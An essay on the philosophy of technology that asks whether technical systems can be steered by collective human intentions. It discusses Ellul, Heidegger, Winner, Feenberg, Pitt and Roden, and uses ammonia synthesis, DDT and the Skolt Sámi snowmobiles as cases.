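# Whether technical systems can be kept aligned with collective human intentions

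## What would it mean for technology to follow collective intentions?

One of the oldest disputes in the philosophy of technology is over whether societies can control technology. Some philosophers hold that techniques, once separated from the human activities that gave them their purpose, develop in directions that no society chose or can reverse. Others reply that people design, use and govern technology at every stage and can therefore redirect it.

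For a long time, few people asked whether technology followed collective intentions. Francis Bacon's *New Atlantis* (1627) presented technology as the road to human flourishing, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Philosophy of Technology*, this optimism lasted well into the nineteenth century. Even Karl Marx did not blame the steam engine for the vices of its owners. Samuel Butler's novel *Erewhon* (1872) marked a turn. Butler imagined a country that punished owning a machine with death, because its people feared that machines would keep improving until they replaced humankind. Critics dominated the philosophy of technology for most of the next century, including the German philosopher Martin Heidegger, the French writer Jacques Ellul, who had trained in law, and the American political scientist Langdon Winner. Few of the critics knew engineering at first hand, and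 they tended to treat technology as a single thing. That habit makes the dispute hard to settle, since a claim about technology in general may be true of an electricity grid but not of a bicycle.

Part of the difficulty is that the word "technology" has broadened in meaning. In *Autonomous Technology*, Winner (1977) compared two editions of Webster's dictionary. The 1909 edition defined technology as the systematic knowledge of the industrial arts, and the 1961 edition defined it as all the means by which a people provides itself with the objects of material culture. Winner thought even the later definition was too narrow, because people used the word for organisations and methods as well as tools.

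### Technique, system and practice

Terms narrower than "technology" are useful here. A technique is a repeatable way of getting a result, with or without a machine. Vaccination schedules and sales scripts are both techniques. Ellul used the French word *technique* in roughly this sense. A technical system consists of connected devices, techniques, organisations and rules that work together. An electricity grid, for example, includes power stations, cables, the companies that run them, control-room procedures, tariffs and safety codes. Anyone who wants to change what the grid does has to change many of these at once.

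A practice is a shared human activity with its own aims and standards. The idea comes from the moral philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, and *Practices and Their Appeal* collects his examples. He counts farming and architecture as practices, but not planting turnips or bricklaying. A person can plant turnips well by following instructions. Farming also involves deciding whether to plant turnips in the field this year, and other farmers can judge whether someone farms well. MacIntyre adds that practices need institutions to survive, and that institutions pursue money, power and prestige. Practitioners have therefore never had full control over their techniques. Medicine, for example, depends on hospitals, which have budgets.

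In his lecture *What Is Philosophy of Technology?* (2003), the philosopher Andrew Feenberg explains that the ancient Greek word *techne* meant the knowledge involved in a kind of making or doing, including its purpose. Medicine was a *techne* that aimed at healing, and a doctor's personal preferences determined neither that aim nor the facts of anatomy. In modern common sense, by contrast, means and ends are independent, so anyone can use a method for their own purposes.

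That independence allows separation, which comes in two degrees. In first-degree separation, people use a technique outside the practice it came from. For example, American prisons have executed prisoners by giving them anaesthetic drugs through an intravenous line. The drugs and the needle come from medicine, but the aim is no longer to heal. People still do the work, though, and they can refuse to.

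In second-degree separation, a technique runs with little or no human participation. With a thermostat, for example, someone sets a temperature and the device then turns the heating on and off. Roden (2018), in *Disconnection at the Limit*, describes a much more extreme case, an artefact that has withdrawn from human social systems altogether. A robot does not meet that description as long as its existence depends on the functions it has for people. Although a thermostat needs no attention from hour to hour, it does not meet the description either, because people install it and pay for its electricity to keep a room warm, and they can change the setting.

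### Shared aims and sums of preferences

A collective intention is an aim that a group holds and acts on as a group, which is different from a wish that many people happen to have. The philosopher John Searle, who gave the term "collective intentionality" its current meaning in 1990, illustrated the difference with an example that the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* retells. People are sitting on the grass when it starts to rain, and they all run to the same shelter. Each intends to get under cover and would do so if the others were not there. Now suppose that the runners are actors and the run is part of their play. They move in the same way, but they intend to do it together. Searle argues that no set of separate "I intend" statements adds up to that "we intend".

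Philosophers disagree about what makes an intention shared. Searle thinks each person has a special kind of intention with "we" in it. Michael Bratman thinks ordinary intentions are enough if they fit together in the right way. Two people may each intend to paint the same house, and know this of each other, but still paint it separately, avoiding each other only by luck. In Bratman's account, they share an intention only if each intends that they paint it together, partly because the other intends it too, and their detailed plans mesh. The plans don't have to be identical. Two people can do the dishes together if one cares only about the brand of washing-up liquid and the other only about hot water, but not if each insists on a different brand and neither will give way. Margaret Gilbert thinks this account leaves out an obligation. In *Shared intention and personal intentions*, she argues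 that people share an intention only when they are jointly committed to intend something as a body, and that if a member drops out, the others have a right to complain.

Despite their disagreements, none of the three accepts that a group intends something merely because most of its members do. An opinion poll that finds a majority in favour of less surveillance therefore reports a sum of preferences, as does a sales figure in its way. Neither is yet an aim around which people have planned anything together. A group can also hold a position that no member holds in private, as when politicians vote for a ban that none of them personally believes in. But a collective intention does not require a group mind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* (2013) points out that when two people intend to visit the Taj Mahal together, the intention belongs to those two, not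 to some third subject.

The intentions of whoever is in charge should not be assumed to be collective. Bratman (2008), in *Modest Sociality and the Distinctiveness of Intention*, starts from small groups in which nobody has authority over the others, such as two people singing a duet, and sets aside the orchestra with its conductor and the school trip with its teacher. Bratman does this to get a simple case, and whole societies cannot run like duets. Still, a conductor's plan may coordinate eighty players without becoming the group's own intention.

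Similarly, a technology can be under someone's control without being under the group's control. *The Varieties Of The Technological Control Problem* recounts a story about Robert Moses, the official who shaped much of modern New York. His biographer, Robert Caro, claimed in 1974 that Moses had ordered low bridges over the roads to Long Island's beaches to keep out buses and the poorer people who rode in them. Later work discredited the claim. Had it been true, the bridges would have done what Moses intended for decades, and the public would have had no say in it.

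### Feenberg's grid

Feenberg's lecture classifies the main theories of technology by whether they treat technology as neutral or as carrying values of its own, and by whether they see it as developing autonomously or under human control. The combinations give four positions.

| | Autonomous | Humanly controlled |
|---|---|---|
| **Neutral** | Determinism: technology advances by its own logic and society adapts | Instrumentalism: technology is a tool, and people choose what to do with it |
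| **Value-laden** | Substantivism: technology brings its own way of life and displaces others | Critical theory: technology frames ways of life, and people can choose among them |

In Feenberg's sense, technology is autonomous if the people who invent and build it merely follow laws internal to technical development and are not free to decide what comes next. Engineers call a train or a car autonomous when it runs by itself. A driverless train on a line that the city could close tomorrow is therefore autonomous only in the engineers' sense. *AI Narrative Breakdown* (2026) argues that "automated" would be the better word for such systems, because somebody outside the system still has to determine its goals and rules.

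Instrumentalism is the view most people hold without thinking about it. Feenberg's example is the American slogan that guns don't kill people, people kill people. If the slogan is right, we can judge only how people use technology, and the damage it does is, as Feenberg puts it in the preface to *Critical Theory of Technology*, an accidental side effect of progress.

Technological determinists agree that technology is neutral but doubt that anyone chooses its course. They think that technical advance drives history and that society has to adjust. Feenberg describes them as usually optimistic about this, because they believe technology serves needs that all humans share. He takes Japan in the Meiji era (1868–1912) as evidence for determinism. The state imported Western technology to grow strong while keeping its traditional values, but the technology soon seemed to be undermining those values.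 Feenberg adds that scholars still dispute how much of its distinctiveness Japan has kept. The case counts against the idea that a society can import technology without changing its values. It is weaker evidence that Japan had no choice, since a government racing to match foreign powers is pursuing an aim of its own.

Substantivists, of whom Heidegger and Ellul are the best known, deny that technology is neutral. Feenberg explains their view by contrasting money, which seems to serve any way of life, with religion, which is itself a way of life and rules out others. Substantivists think technology is like religion, because a society that adopts it commits itself to efficiency and power, whatever it hoped to use the technology for. *From Essentialism to Constructivism* summarizes their argument that means and ends cannot be separated because the tools people use shape how they live.

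Feenberg puts himself in the last cell, critical theory. Critical theorists of technology agree that it carries values, but they think those values depend on design and law, which people can change. For example, legislators can choose whether to permit or ban guns, and their choice affects what it is like to live in the country. Critical theory is one version of the embedding view, the broader position that technology stays tied to human purposes and that people can reshape it through those purposes.

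The grid classifies philosophers better than it classifies technologies, because its columns treat control as either present or absent, while actual control varies in degree and from one system to another. Someone could consistently be an instrumentalist about hammers and a substantivist about cars.

### Four complaints about control

People who say that technology is out of control may mean that nobody chose it, that nobody foresaw its effects, that it changes what people value, or that nobody can correct it. Winner's book has separate headings for "technological drift", "reverse adaptation" (people fitting their ends to the means they have), and the loss of agency in complex systems. Less careful writers tend to treat proof of one complaint as proof of all of them.

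A technology that nobody chose is not necessarily hard to change. Feenberg notes that skilled users introduced email, which the Internet's designers had not planned. No public body ever decided that offices should rely on it. Yet office workers who are sick of weekend email can stop sending it as soon as they agree to.

People can fail to foresee what a technology will do and still be able to stop it. The mathematician Norbert Wiener, a founder of the study of self-regulating machines, liked to cite Goethe's poem about a sorcerer's apprentice who enchants a broom to fetch water, then can't stop the resulting flood because he has forgotten the word that ends the spell. His master returns and stops the flood by saying the word, even though no one foresaw it. Foresight still matters, because by the time people discover a harm, much may already depend on its cause.

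A technology may change people's values and still be open to correction, as Feenberg holds. *In and Out of Control*, a reworking of Ellul's theory, argues that technical development may be uncontrollable and self-augmenting, meaning that existing techniques keep making new ones possible without anyone planning the whole. It finds no grounds, however, for thinking that this development prescribes any particular set of values. Evidence that smartphones have changed what people want from friendship therefore doesn't show that people are unable to change smartphones.

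Only the complaint that nobody can correct a technology denies that it is steerable.

### The test of steerability

A system is steerable if it would change course, in reasonable time and at bearable cost, were the group's settled aims to change. Feenberg's lecture gives a similar definition, in which technology would be under human control if people could "determine the next step in its evolution in accordance with our intentions". Both definitions concern what would happen if people came to want something else, so a system's present state can't settle whether it is steerable. A system that suits everyone today may do so by luck and be impossible to change later, while one that has run unchanged for fifty years may be steerable and have stayed the same only because nobody wanted it to change.

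An imaginary town's traffic system includes its roads, signals, buses, parking rules and drivers, and the council that manages them. After a year of meetings and a local election, the residents adopt a new aim that a ten-year-old should be able to walk to school alone. The council can retime the signals within days and lower the speed limit within months. Bus lanes take longer and cost more. But if earlier councils let the supermarket, the hospital and half the housing move out to the ring road, most families will need a car for nearly everything, and undoing that could take thirty years. The town can then steer the speed of its traffic but can hardly steer its dependence on cars.

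A judgment about whether a technology follows collective intentions is of little use unless we specify the aim, the group, the deadline and what the group would have to give up. If the road past the school is a national highway, the town may be unable to reroute it, while the national government could. Two people may also agree on every fact about the ring road but disagree about whether thirty years is reasonable. No definition will settle that disagreement, but applying the test shows what they disagree about.

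The test also explains why private wishes are poor evidence about control. Every parent in the town might want the children to walk, yet drive them because the other parents' cars make the street dangerous. This doesn't show that the traffic is out of control, because nobody has tried to steer it yet. Like Searle's runners in the rain, the parents are each acting separately. If they got together and had the street closed for half an hour each morning, they would find out whether they can control the traffic.

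A substantivist will object that this test is too easy to pass. People who grow up in a town built around the car come to like cars, and may never want the changes that would show whether the town can alter its roads. The objection is fair, and the test does not answer it, because it covers only whether the town could change its roads if its people wanted to, not how they came to want what they want.

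## Why did Ellul and Winner think technology had escaped control?

Jacques Ellul thought that whole societies had become like the town whose people are too fond of cars to change its roads. In *The Technological Society*, first published in French in 1954, Ellul (1964) argued that no one could check or guide the technical world. Langdon Winner accepted much of this diagnosis but explained it in a way that leaves room for people to act.

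### Ellul's theory of technique

Ellul used the word "technique" for every method that people have worked out by reasoning and that is the most efficient available for its purpose, whether that is weaving cloth or winning an election. People have always had methods, but Ellul saw something new in the habit of comparing them deliberately, in every field, to find the single best one. A woodcutter who swings an axe the way his father did is only following a method, while a consultant who times forty woodcutters and rewrites the job for all of them is practising technique in Ellul's full sense.

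Ellul gave modern technique five features: automatism, self-augmentation, monism, universalism and autonomy.

Ellul's idea of automatism is that nobody really chooses between technical methods. Once experts have measured the alternatives, he argued, one comes out ahead, and adopting it is no more a decision than recognizing that four is greater than three. In a passage that Winner quotes, Ellul describes the human being as "a device for recording effects and results obtained by various techniques". A hospital board that replaces one operation with another because more patients survive the new one seems to be choosing, but a machine could compare the two survival rates just as well.

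In self-augmentation, existing techniques lead to new ones through small improvements made by thousands of people. Ellul thought no civilisation could reverse this growth, and that it sped up because each new technique could combine with all the earlier ones. He compared the individual to a slug, or false coin, that starts a slot machine and then plays no part in its operation. David Roden later based a revised version of the theory on self-augmentation.

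Ellul used "monism" to mean that techniques are so closely connected that a society cannot keep the good ones and refuse the bad. One of his examples is a machine that does the work of many employees. Defenders of capitalism tell the displaced workers that new jobs will appear in time, while socialist planners retrain them or send them to work in another part of the country. Ellul thought both answers inhumane and concluded that technique itself caused the suffering, whatever the economic system. That conclusion goes too far, because waiting without a wage is a different hardship from moving to a guaranteed job, and a government can decide which of them people face and how much of the machine's proceeds to spend on easing it.

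Universalism means that technique spreads to every country and into every activity, including leisure. Ellul describes a man who comes home worn out by work that makes no sense to him and goes to the cinema, where he can imagine himself as the hero who kills the villain. The film relieves a strain that other techniques have caused, and the next morning he can go back to work.

The claim that technology has escaped control depends mostly on the idea that technology is autonomous. Ellul held that politics and morality no longer direct technique, although physics and biology still constrain it. Governments seem to contradict this when they fund some technologies and ban others. Ellul replied that state intervention for sentimental or theoretical reasons achieves nothing or does harm, while intervention for reasons of political technique merely produces the combined effect of two techniques.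 He allowed no other possibility, so no intervention could count against his theory. He could attribute a failed ban to sentiment and a successful one to technique.

### How bread changed to suit the machines

Ellul borrowed an example from the historian Sigfried Giedion, who had studied the mechanisation of baking. Dough is a living substance, so the mechanised bakeries had to work at its pace, with more stages, more pauses and more precautions than the old bakeries needed. The big machines saved no time and only gave work to more people. Manufacturers then tried to change the bread so that machines could handle it. As Ellul tells it, mechanisation eventually succeeded because people's taste changed.

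Ellul thought that efficiency displaced other standards all over modern life, as it did in baking. Before mechanisation, a method that spoiled the bread was a bad method. Afterwards, what the machines required helped to determine what counted as bread. People got used to the new loaf and stopped judging bread by the old standard, without anyone having to win an argument about whether flavour mattered.

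The story also weakens his argument. If the mechanised bakeries at first saved neither time nor labour, efficiency cannot explain why their owners persisted with them. The owners must have had some other reason, perhaps the hope of larger sales or a more uniform loaf.

### Why Ellul saw no remedy

Ellul's last chapter considers two remedies that technicians had proposed. One was to build further devices, such as "thinking machines", to help people manage the devices they already had. Ellul thought this would only add to the technical environment people were failing to master. The other remedy was to decide again what technology was for. Ellul argued that technicians could work only with aims they could calculate, so they would measure human needs and leave out whatever did not fit the mathematics. He doubted that even comfort still served as an aim, and pointed to the scientists at Los Alamos,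 who lived in the middle of a desert because their experiments were dangerous.

In a later book, *The Technological System*, Ellul (1980) argued that technology had gone beyond shaping society and become a system. He illustrated the change with Georges Seurat's account of factories. In the old factory, stocks of parts separated groups of machines, so a breakdown in one did not affect the others. In the new one, each machine carries out one stage of a continuous flow, and operators often run the whole factory from a single control room. Ellul admitted that such a factory needs trained and attentive people who will not strike or commit sabotage, because the damage would be immense. He meant this as a sign of how tightly the system binds its parts. It is also a reason to doubt that the system is autonomous, since people who could do that much damage by stopping work have a good deal of power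 over it.

### Heidegger's route

Martin Heidegger reached a similar conclusion without basing his argument on efficiency. In *The Question Concerning Technology* (1954), he argued that modern technology is fundamentally a way in which things appear to people. To the engineers of a hydroelectric plant, the Rhine appears as a supply of water pressure. In the same way, a forest appears as timber, and people may begin to appear as human resources. Heidegger called such things "standing-reserve", meaning stock ready for use, and he called the outlook itself "enframing". People who want to control technology share this outlook, because they treat technology as one more thing to manage. Heidegger therefore put little faith in regulation. In a 1955 address, he advised people to use technical devices while staying inwardly free to let go of them. His view is harder to test than Ellul's, because he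 does not identify any decision that enframing would stop a society from making.

### Winner on drift

Winner agreed with Ellul that much technical change happens without anyone directing it, but he did not think it followed a law. He described what he called technological drift, in which many innovations move in different directions, people adopt each one for narrow reasons, and nobody is responsible for their combined effects.

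His most detailed example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Sámi, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to their district for fishing trips, and the herders soon adopted it for their work. Snowmobiles let them finish the annual round-up in a single operation, so they stopped spending the winter close to their animals. Tame reindeer became wild again, and the herds had fewer calves, possibly because the chases strained pregnant females. Snowmobiles also cost money to buy and run, and many families had to sell their animals. Some eventually gave up herding, and a highly equal society very quickly became clearly unequal.

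The herders chose the snowmobile for a sensible reason, but they did not choose the changes that followed. Pelto thought that neither technology nor culture alone could explain what happened. The case is good evidence that a community can transform itself without foreseeing or intending it, but weaker evidence that the community could not have corrected its course, because Winner does not describe any joint attempt by the herders to do so.

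Drift also causes problems for democratic politics. In the pluralist theory of American government, people who share an interest organise, make demands and bargain with other groups. But people can't organise against an effect they haven't noticed, and by the time they notice it, they may only be able to ask for compensation. Winner calls this kind of politics "barndoor closure", because it begins after the horses have left.

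Winner thought people could have prevented some of technology's unintended effects. City governments, for example, could have predicted that noise would rise and limited it before it endangered health. He thought societies seldom take such precautions because they expect new technologies to do more than their makers intended, and welcome the extra effects as progress. He called this "voluntary determinism".

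### The technological imperative

A technology often works only if people rearrange its surroundings. Winner called this the technological imperative and insisted that it had nothing to do with "any occult force". Cars, for example, need fuel supplies, repair shops and roads. Once surgeons could transplant hearts, donor hearts became scarce, and hospitals had to find donors.

The argument is that anyone who wants a result and has chosen a method must also supply whatever that method requires. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, since both commit people to a long series of further actions that they can't list in advance. He added that these requirements come to feel like moral duties. Once a society relies on electricity for the basic activities of life, a person who objects to another power station can look stupid or malicious.

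These necessities are all conditional, however. Hospitals need donated hearts only if they transplant them. A society can always escape a requirement by giving up the result, though it may consider the loss too great. The imperative therefore explains why changing course becomes difficult, but does not show that it is impossible.

### Reverse adaptation

Winner's most original idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to fit the means available. He gives the example of the College Board, whose computer-scored tests American pupils took to get into college. The tests could measure only what a pupil could show by marking squares on a sheet. Teachers and pupils learned this, and many final-year pupils spent much of their time practising for the tests. An official of the testing organisation reported that teachers were asking for a test of writing, because schools would not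 value writing otherwise. Schools had first used the test to check progress towards their educational aims, but now it was shaping those aims.

Winner thought large organisations had a standing reason to behave like this. A system with many interdependent parts can fail if one part fails, so its managers plan ahead and try to control whatever the plan depends on. Customers or voters who are free to change their minds about what the system is for are also a source of uncertainty, which gives managers a motive to influence its aims as well as its supplies. Following the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, Winner notes that large firms escape the discipline of the market by buying up their suppliers, using their size to set prices, and signing long-term contracts. He adds that firms also gain influence over their regulators, and that an organisation that has finished its original task may look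 for a new mission to suit its existing staff and equipment. He thought the best examples of political influence were public agencies such as the US Army Corps of Engineers.

If this is right, a system might pass the steerability test and still not be under the public's control, because its managers had helped set the public's aims. But reverse adaptation comes in degrees. For example, advertising may raise demand for cars without creating people's wish to visit their relatives.

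### Why Winner blamed neglect

Winner sometimes wrote as if systems made decisions, but he explained that by "system" he meant a large collection of equipment and people, "with human beings fully present, acting, and thinking". He argued that out-of-control technological change involves both a real process, such as drift, and people disposed to let it continue with little interference. Ellul focused almost entirely on the process, while Winner also emphasized the disposition, which people can change.

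Winner drew a moral from Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein*, in which Victor Frankenstein brings a creature to life, is horrified by it and runs away. The creature turns violent only after Victor and everyone else have rejected it. Winner thought Victor's failure was to release something powerful into the world without caring for it or giving it a place there, and that modern societies treated their technologies the same way. They argue at length over a law before they pass it, but let a new technology rearrange work and family life with hardly any debate.

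Some people are more to blame than others. The wreck of an oil tanker can be traced to decisions about ship design, company structure and shipping rules. A few people made those decisions, and most of those who live with the results "do not remember having been consulted". Winner later raised this complaint against sociologists who studied only the groups that took part in design.

### Epistemological Luddism

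The original Luddites were English textile workers who smashed machinery in the early nineteenth century. According to Winner, they opposed a new machine unless it improved both the product and the work. Winner proposed an "epistemological Luddism" in which people disconnect a technology for a while, without destroying it, to learn how it has been affecting them.

A group might agree, for example, to live without cars, television or telephones for a set period. Its members would record what they missed, which habits broke down and what discomfort they felt, as a doctor might observe a patient coming off a drug. They would then decide whether to take the technology back and on what terms. An institution such as a school or factory could disconnect part of its technical organisation and study the confusion that followed. Winner thought the most important version required no direct action. When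 a failing system broke down, people could decline to repair it and look for something different.

Winner's proposal partly answers the substantivist's worry about the town that has come to love its cars. Residents who have lived without cars for a month can better judge whether they want them or just can't imagine the alternative. But Winner ruled out anything that would endanger life, so a household could switch off its television but a city couldn't switch off its water supply. The method therefore works least well on the systems people depend on most. A short trial may also mislead, because a month without cars in a town with few buses shows how badly people cope before anyone has built an alternative.

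### Is technique an agent?

The American philosopher Joseph Pitt objects that theories like Ellul's treat an abstraction as an agent. In *Thinking About Technology* (2000), Pitt defines technology as "humanity at work". On this definition, there is no separate thing called Technology that could escape human control, only people who make and use tools. In his view, people who say they fear technology really fear what other people will do with it.

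Ellul invites the objection that he treats technique as a person. He wrote that it "tolerates no judgment from without" and that it demands immediate application. He could reply that these phrases are shorthand for a pattern in what people do, as when an economist says that the market has lost confidence. That reply is fair if his claims can be restated with people as their subjects, and often they can. Ellul himself wrote that people hurry to apply new techniques because they are expensive, and investors want dividends while governments want prestige or military strength. But restating the claim this way weakens his theory, because if impatient investors are the cause, a law that made them wait for safety tests would slow the technique down.

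Pitt's objection therefore succeeds against Ellul's strongest claim, that technique directs itself. It is much weaker against Winner, who already counted people as parts of his systems. It also does not rule out drift. People drove the snowmobiles, yet no person or group decided that the Skolt Sámi should become unequal. Pitt can say that the Sámi failed to assess the snowmobile before adopting it, and Winner would agree.

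### Have environmental movements proved Ellul wrong?

Ellul used the insecticide DDT as an example of people adopting a technique before they understood its effects. Its promoters announced that it was harmless to warm-blooded animals, and people spread it widely before researchers discovered that it could poison those animals. But Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring* (1962) helped start a campaign against the chemical, and in 1972 the American government banned most uses of it.

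Ellul argued that people abandon a harmful technique only as a consequence of some new technical advance, and American farmers did replace DDT with other insecticides. He also thought that modern societies tend to treat the damage from one technique with another instead of removing the cause. His argument has some merit, but the objection from DDT still succeeds against him. The campaigners wanted the harm to birds and other wildlife to count as a reason against using DDT, whatever it did for crops, and after 1972 American farmers could no longer ignore that reason. This is the kind of outside judgement that Ellul said technique does not tolerate.

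In a foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, Ellul denied that he was a fatalist and said that events would turn out as he described if people gave up their responsibility for values. In the 1970s he campaigned against plans to develop the Aquitaine coast for tourism, which suggests he thought protest could make a difference.

Winner's position is easier to defend, because he never denied that such campaigns could succeed. He wished the campaigners well but compared their work to firefighting. They deal with one insecticide or one motorway at a time, usually after the harm has begun, without changing the habits that will produce the next one. The history of DDT fits this description, since it shows that a society can correct a technology but may wait a long time before trying.

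### Efficient at what?

Efficiency is the ratio of what a process produces to what it uses up, so a method is efficient only in relation to a chosen output and input. A small farm may grow more food per hectare than a large one but less per hour of work. Which farm is more efficient depends on whether land or labour matters more, and someone has to decide that because measurement can't settle it.

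This is a serious problem for automatism. Ellul's comparison with three and four works only when everyone has already agreed on a single scale. The bakery machines made the old bread poorly but a different bread well, so whether they were better depended on which bread people wanted. *The Sociology of Technique*, a chapter of Frank Elwell's book on Ellul, defines technique as the most efficient way of reaching an organisation's goals. This definition specifies what the method is efficient at, but it also makes the choice of method depend on the people who set those goals.

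Ellul could reply that in practice nobody stops to set the aims. Organisations prefer aims they can measure, such as output per hour, and each new measurement technique strengthens that preference. This may well be true, but it is a claim about how organisations behave, and it allows for exceptions. The objection therefore defeats automatism as Ellul stated it, but not Winner's idea of reverse adaptation. For example, a school that trains its pupils for a multiple-choice exam can say exactly what its teaching is efficient at, but it took that aim from the exam.

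## Does a technique become uncontrollable once it leaves the practice it came from?

*In and Out of Control*, by the philosopher David Roden, separates Ellul's claim that technique is essentially the pursuit of efficiency from his account of the conditions in which techniques develop without anyone directing them. Roden rejects the claim about efficiency but keeps a version of the account of autonomy, so the objections to Ellul's automatism don't apply to Roden's argument.

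Roden also argues that the two parts conflict. Techniques can spread through a society only if people can repeat them in different settings, but what is efficient in one setting may be wasteful in another. A milking machine that saves labour on a farm with two hundred cows would waste money on a farm with three. If a method had to be the most efficient one to count as a technique, the machine would stop being a technique on the smaller farm, even though it is the same machine and the farmer can still use it.

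### Repeating a sign and repeating a technique

Roden explains how a technique can move between settings using the French philosopher Jacques Derrida's idea of iterability, the capacity of a sign to work again in new circumstances. For example, a shopkeeper's note saying "Back in ten minutes" is useful only because customers can understand it when the shopkeeper isn't there. But that means they can also understand it the next day, when it is no longer true, or when a friend puts it somewhere else as a joke. Nobody can write a note that customers can read but that becomes unreadable when someone misuses it. As Roden summarizes Derrida's point, symbols are repeatable only if people can also abuse them, so no fixed rules of use can define a symbol.

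Derrida aimed this argument partly at the Oxford philosopher J. L. Austin, who had set aside promises made by actors on stage as parasitic on real ones. Derrida replied that an actor and a bridegroom can both speak the words of a promise because the words are repeatable.

Roden applies the same reasoning to techniques. A procedure that only its inventor could carry out, once, in one workshop, would hardly be a technique. When other people can repeat it, they can do so for reasons the inventor never had. Roden adds that repetition always depends on some particular mechanism, and that different mechanisms support different cultural forms. A score and a sound recording both allow people to repeat a piece of music, but only a recording lets listeners memorize how a particular singer breathes.

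Roden sometimes draws more from Derrida than the argument supports. He says that if fixed rules can't define symbols, there are no meanings. But people can use a chess bishop as a paperweight without changing how bishops move. That people can break a rule shows only that having a rule doesn't guarantee people will follow it. Roden could reply that later uses can change the rule itself. His example is a constitutional right to privacy, whose meaning depends partly on decisions nobody has made yet. Earlier legal decisions do constrain later ones without determining them, but law is also a practice in which people keep deciding together what their rules require.

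### From copying to loss of control

Roden (2014) devoted a chapter of *Posthuman Life*, "New Substantivism", to the theory. In *Promethean and Posthuman Freedom*, he summarizes his argument that modern technical systems are so complex, and their functions so indeterminate, that no society can bind them to its norms in the long run. A technology's function is indeterminate if nothing permanently settles what it is for.

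The argument can be reconstructed in five steps:

1. People can repeat a technique apart from the practice in which it began.
2. The technique's original purpose does not fix what it does in a new setting.
3. Techniques combine, and their combinations make further techniques possible.
4. No shared norm covers all the resulting techniques and uses.
5. Therefore, no society can bring the whole under its collective values.

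Ammonia synthesis is a good test of this argument. Crops need nitrogen in a form their roots can absorb, and in the nineteenth century many farmers bought it as saltpetre from Chile. Arms manufacturers bought the same saltpetre to make explosives. In 1909 the German chemist Fritz Haber showed that nitrogen from the air would combine with hydrogen, under high pressure and over a catalyst, to form ammonia. Carl Bosch and his colleagues at the chemical company BASF scaled up Haber's apparatus for a factory, which opened at Oppau in 1913 and made fertiliser.

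War broke out the next year, and the British navy cut Germany off from Chile. BASF promised the government it would turn ammonia into nitrates for munitions, and by May 1915 it was doing so on a large scale. After the war the company went back to selling fertiliser. Farmers now use most of the world's synthetic ammonia, and nearly half of humanity depends on food grown with it.

### How much of the argument holds?

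Ammonia synthesis supports the claim that people can repeat a technique for different purposes, since the reaction is the same whether the ammonia is used for fertilizer or explosives. But repeating it was hard. The plant that the American government built at Sheffield, Alabama, in 1918 to use a version of the process never worked properly. American engineers could read BASF's patents but lacked the company's experience with catalysts. Roden's point that repetition depends on particular mechanisms helps to explain this failure. It also suggests that whoever controls the equipment and training needed to copy a technique has some control over where it goes.

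Ammonia synthesis came from industrial chemistry, and the saltpetre it replaced had already been used in both farming and weapons, so it did not leave a practice that had once kept it under control. This is consistent with Roden's argument, which requires only that no single use determines what a technique is for. The history does count against a more nostalgic version, in which techniques are safe until they leave the practice they came from.

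A technique's original purpose does not fix its later uses, but it can influence them. BASF could not fill shells with the ammonia Oppau produced. It had to build further equipment to convert the ammonia, under an agreement with the government, so identifiable people had to decide on the new use and could have refused. Other changes of function need no such decision. In 1921 workers at Oppau used small explosive charges to loosen fertiliser that had set hard in storage. They had done this many times before and thought it was safe, but this time the fertiliser itself exploded and killed more than five hundred people.

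The record also supports the idea that techniques combine and lead to more techniques. The engineers who had learned to run reactions at high pressure went on to make methanol, and then petrol from coal. Cheap nitrogen later made it worthwhile to breed short-stemmed wheat, because taller plants fell over when heavily fertilised. No one planned this whole sequence, but people did plan many of its parts, and governments and foundations paid for much of the wheat breeding. Self-augmentation therefore involves many decisions that people could have made differently, even though nobody decides the overall result.

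A shared norm can cover all these uses if it only sets limits, but not if it has to specify a purpose. A farmer judges ammonia by the harvest, an artillery officer by whether shells go off, and a refrigeration engineer by how well it carries heat away from a cold store. They have no common aim, but all three need to keep a toxic gas from leaking, so one safety rule can cover every use. A tax on carbon dioxide would likewise apply to every ammonia plant that runs on natural gas, whoever its customers were.

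Roden argues from complexity that no set of norms could ever be adequate, because people write rules for the functions they know about and new functions keep appearing. The Oppau explosion fits this claim well, but the 2020 explosion in Beirut does not. About 2,750 tonnes of ammonium nitrate had lain in a warehouse at the port for years, and officials had received repeated warnings about it before it blew up and killed more than two hundred people. The danger was common knowledge by then, and the authorities failed to act on it. A theory of uncontrollable technology should not count every failure to apply a known rule as evidence that no rule could work.

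### From the parts to the whole

Even if all the earlier steps are true, they don't show that people are unable to correct a particular technique. A doctor can bring down a fever without being able to predict or govern everything that happens in the patient's body. European Union rules stop shops from selling fertiliser rich in ammonium nitrate to the general public, while farmers can still buy it. Legislators could write these rules without a theory of every possible use of nitrogen, because they only needed to know about one harmful use and have a way of making it harder.

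The conclusion is also less alarming under the steerability test, which is whether a particular group could change a system's course to achieve a particular aim. A town that wants its children to be able to walk to school, for example, doesn't need to govern the chemical industry. No group has an aim for technology as a whole, so it is hard to say what steering all of it would involve.

Roden's conclusion can still survive in a weaker form, because a society may be able to correct any one harm but not all of them. If ten harmful uses of technology appear every year, and a society has enough inspectors, courts and public attention to correct six, it will have a backlog of forty after ten years. The backlog will grow faster every year if new techniques multiply faster than institutions grow.

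Iterability explains why new uses are always possible, but this version of the argument depends on how often they appear and how quickly people respond. Separation alone doesn't determine either. A society can hire more inspectors, write rules that cover many uses at once, or require manufacturers to test products before selling them. A correction may also create new problems, as when a ban in one country moves production to another with weaker rules. To defend a pessimistic conclusion about the long run, Roden would need evidence that new problems arise faster than people can learn to deal with them.

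### A process without values of its own

Even if a process is uncontrollable, Roden finds no reason to think that it prescribes particular values. Ellul, by contrast, thought technique would make efficiency the master value everywhere. Roden later writes that planetary technology is "not even an autonomous monster ruled by impersonal principles of efficiency".

Roden therefore doesn't fit neatly into Feenberg's grid. He agrees with the substantivists that technology changes how people live and what they care about, but he denies that it pushes them all in the same direction. In his account, technology is autonomous but doesn't develop toward a particular end, so his theory doesn't support optimistic determinists either.

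The limit matters in practice because people often move from "nobody controls this" to "this is taking us somewhere terrible". Ammonia synthesis helped prolong a war and has since fed billions of people, and neither result was the hidden purpose of the process. But a process can do great harm without imposing any values. Nitrogen that washes off fields feeds algae in coastal waters. When the algae die and rot, this uses up the oxygen that fish need, and fishermen lose their living.

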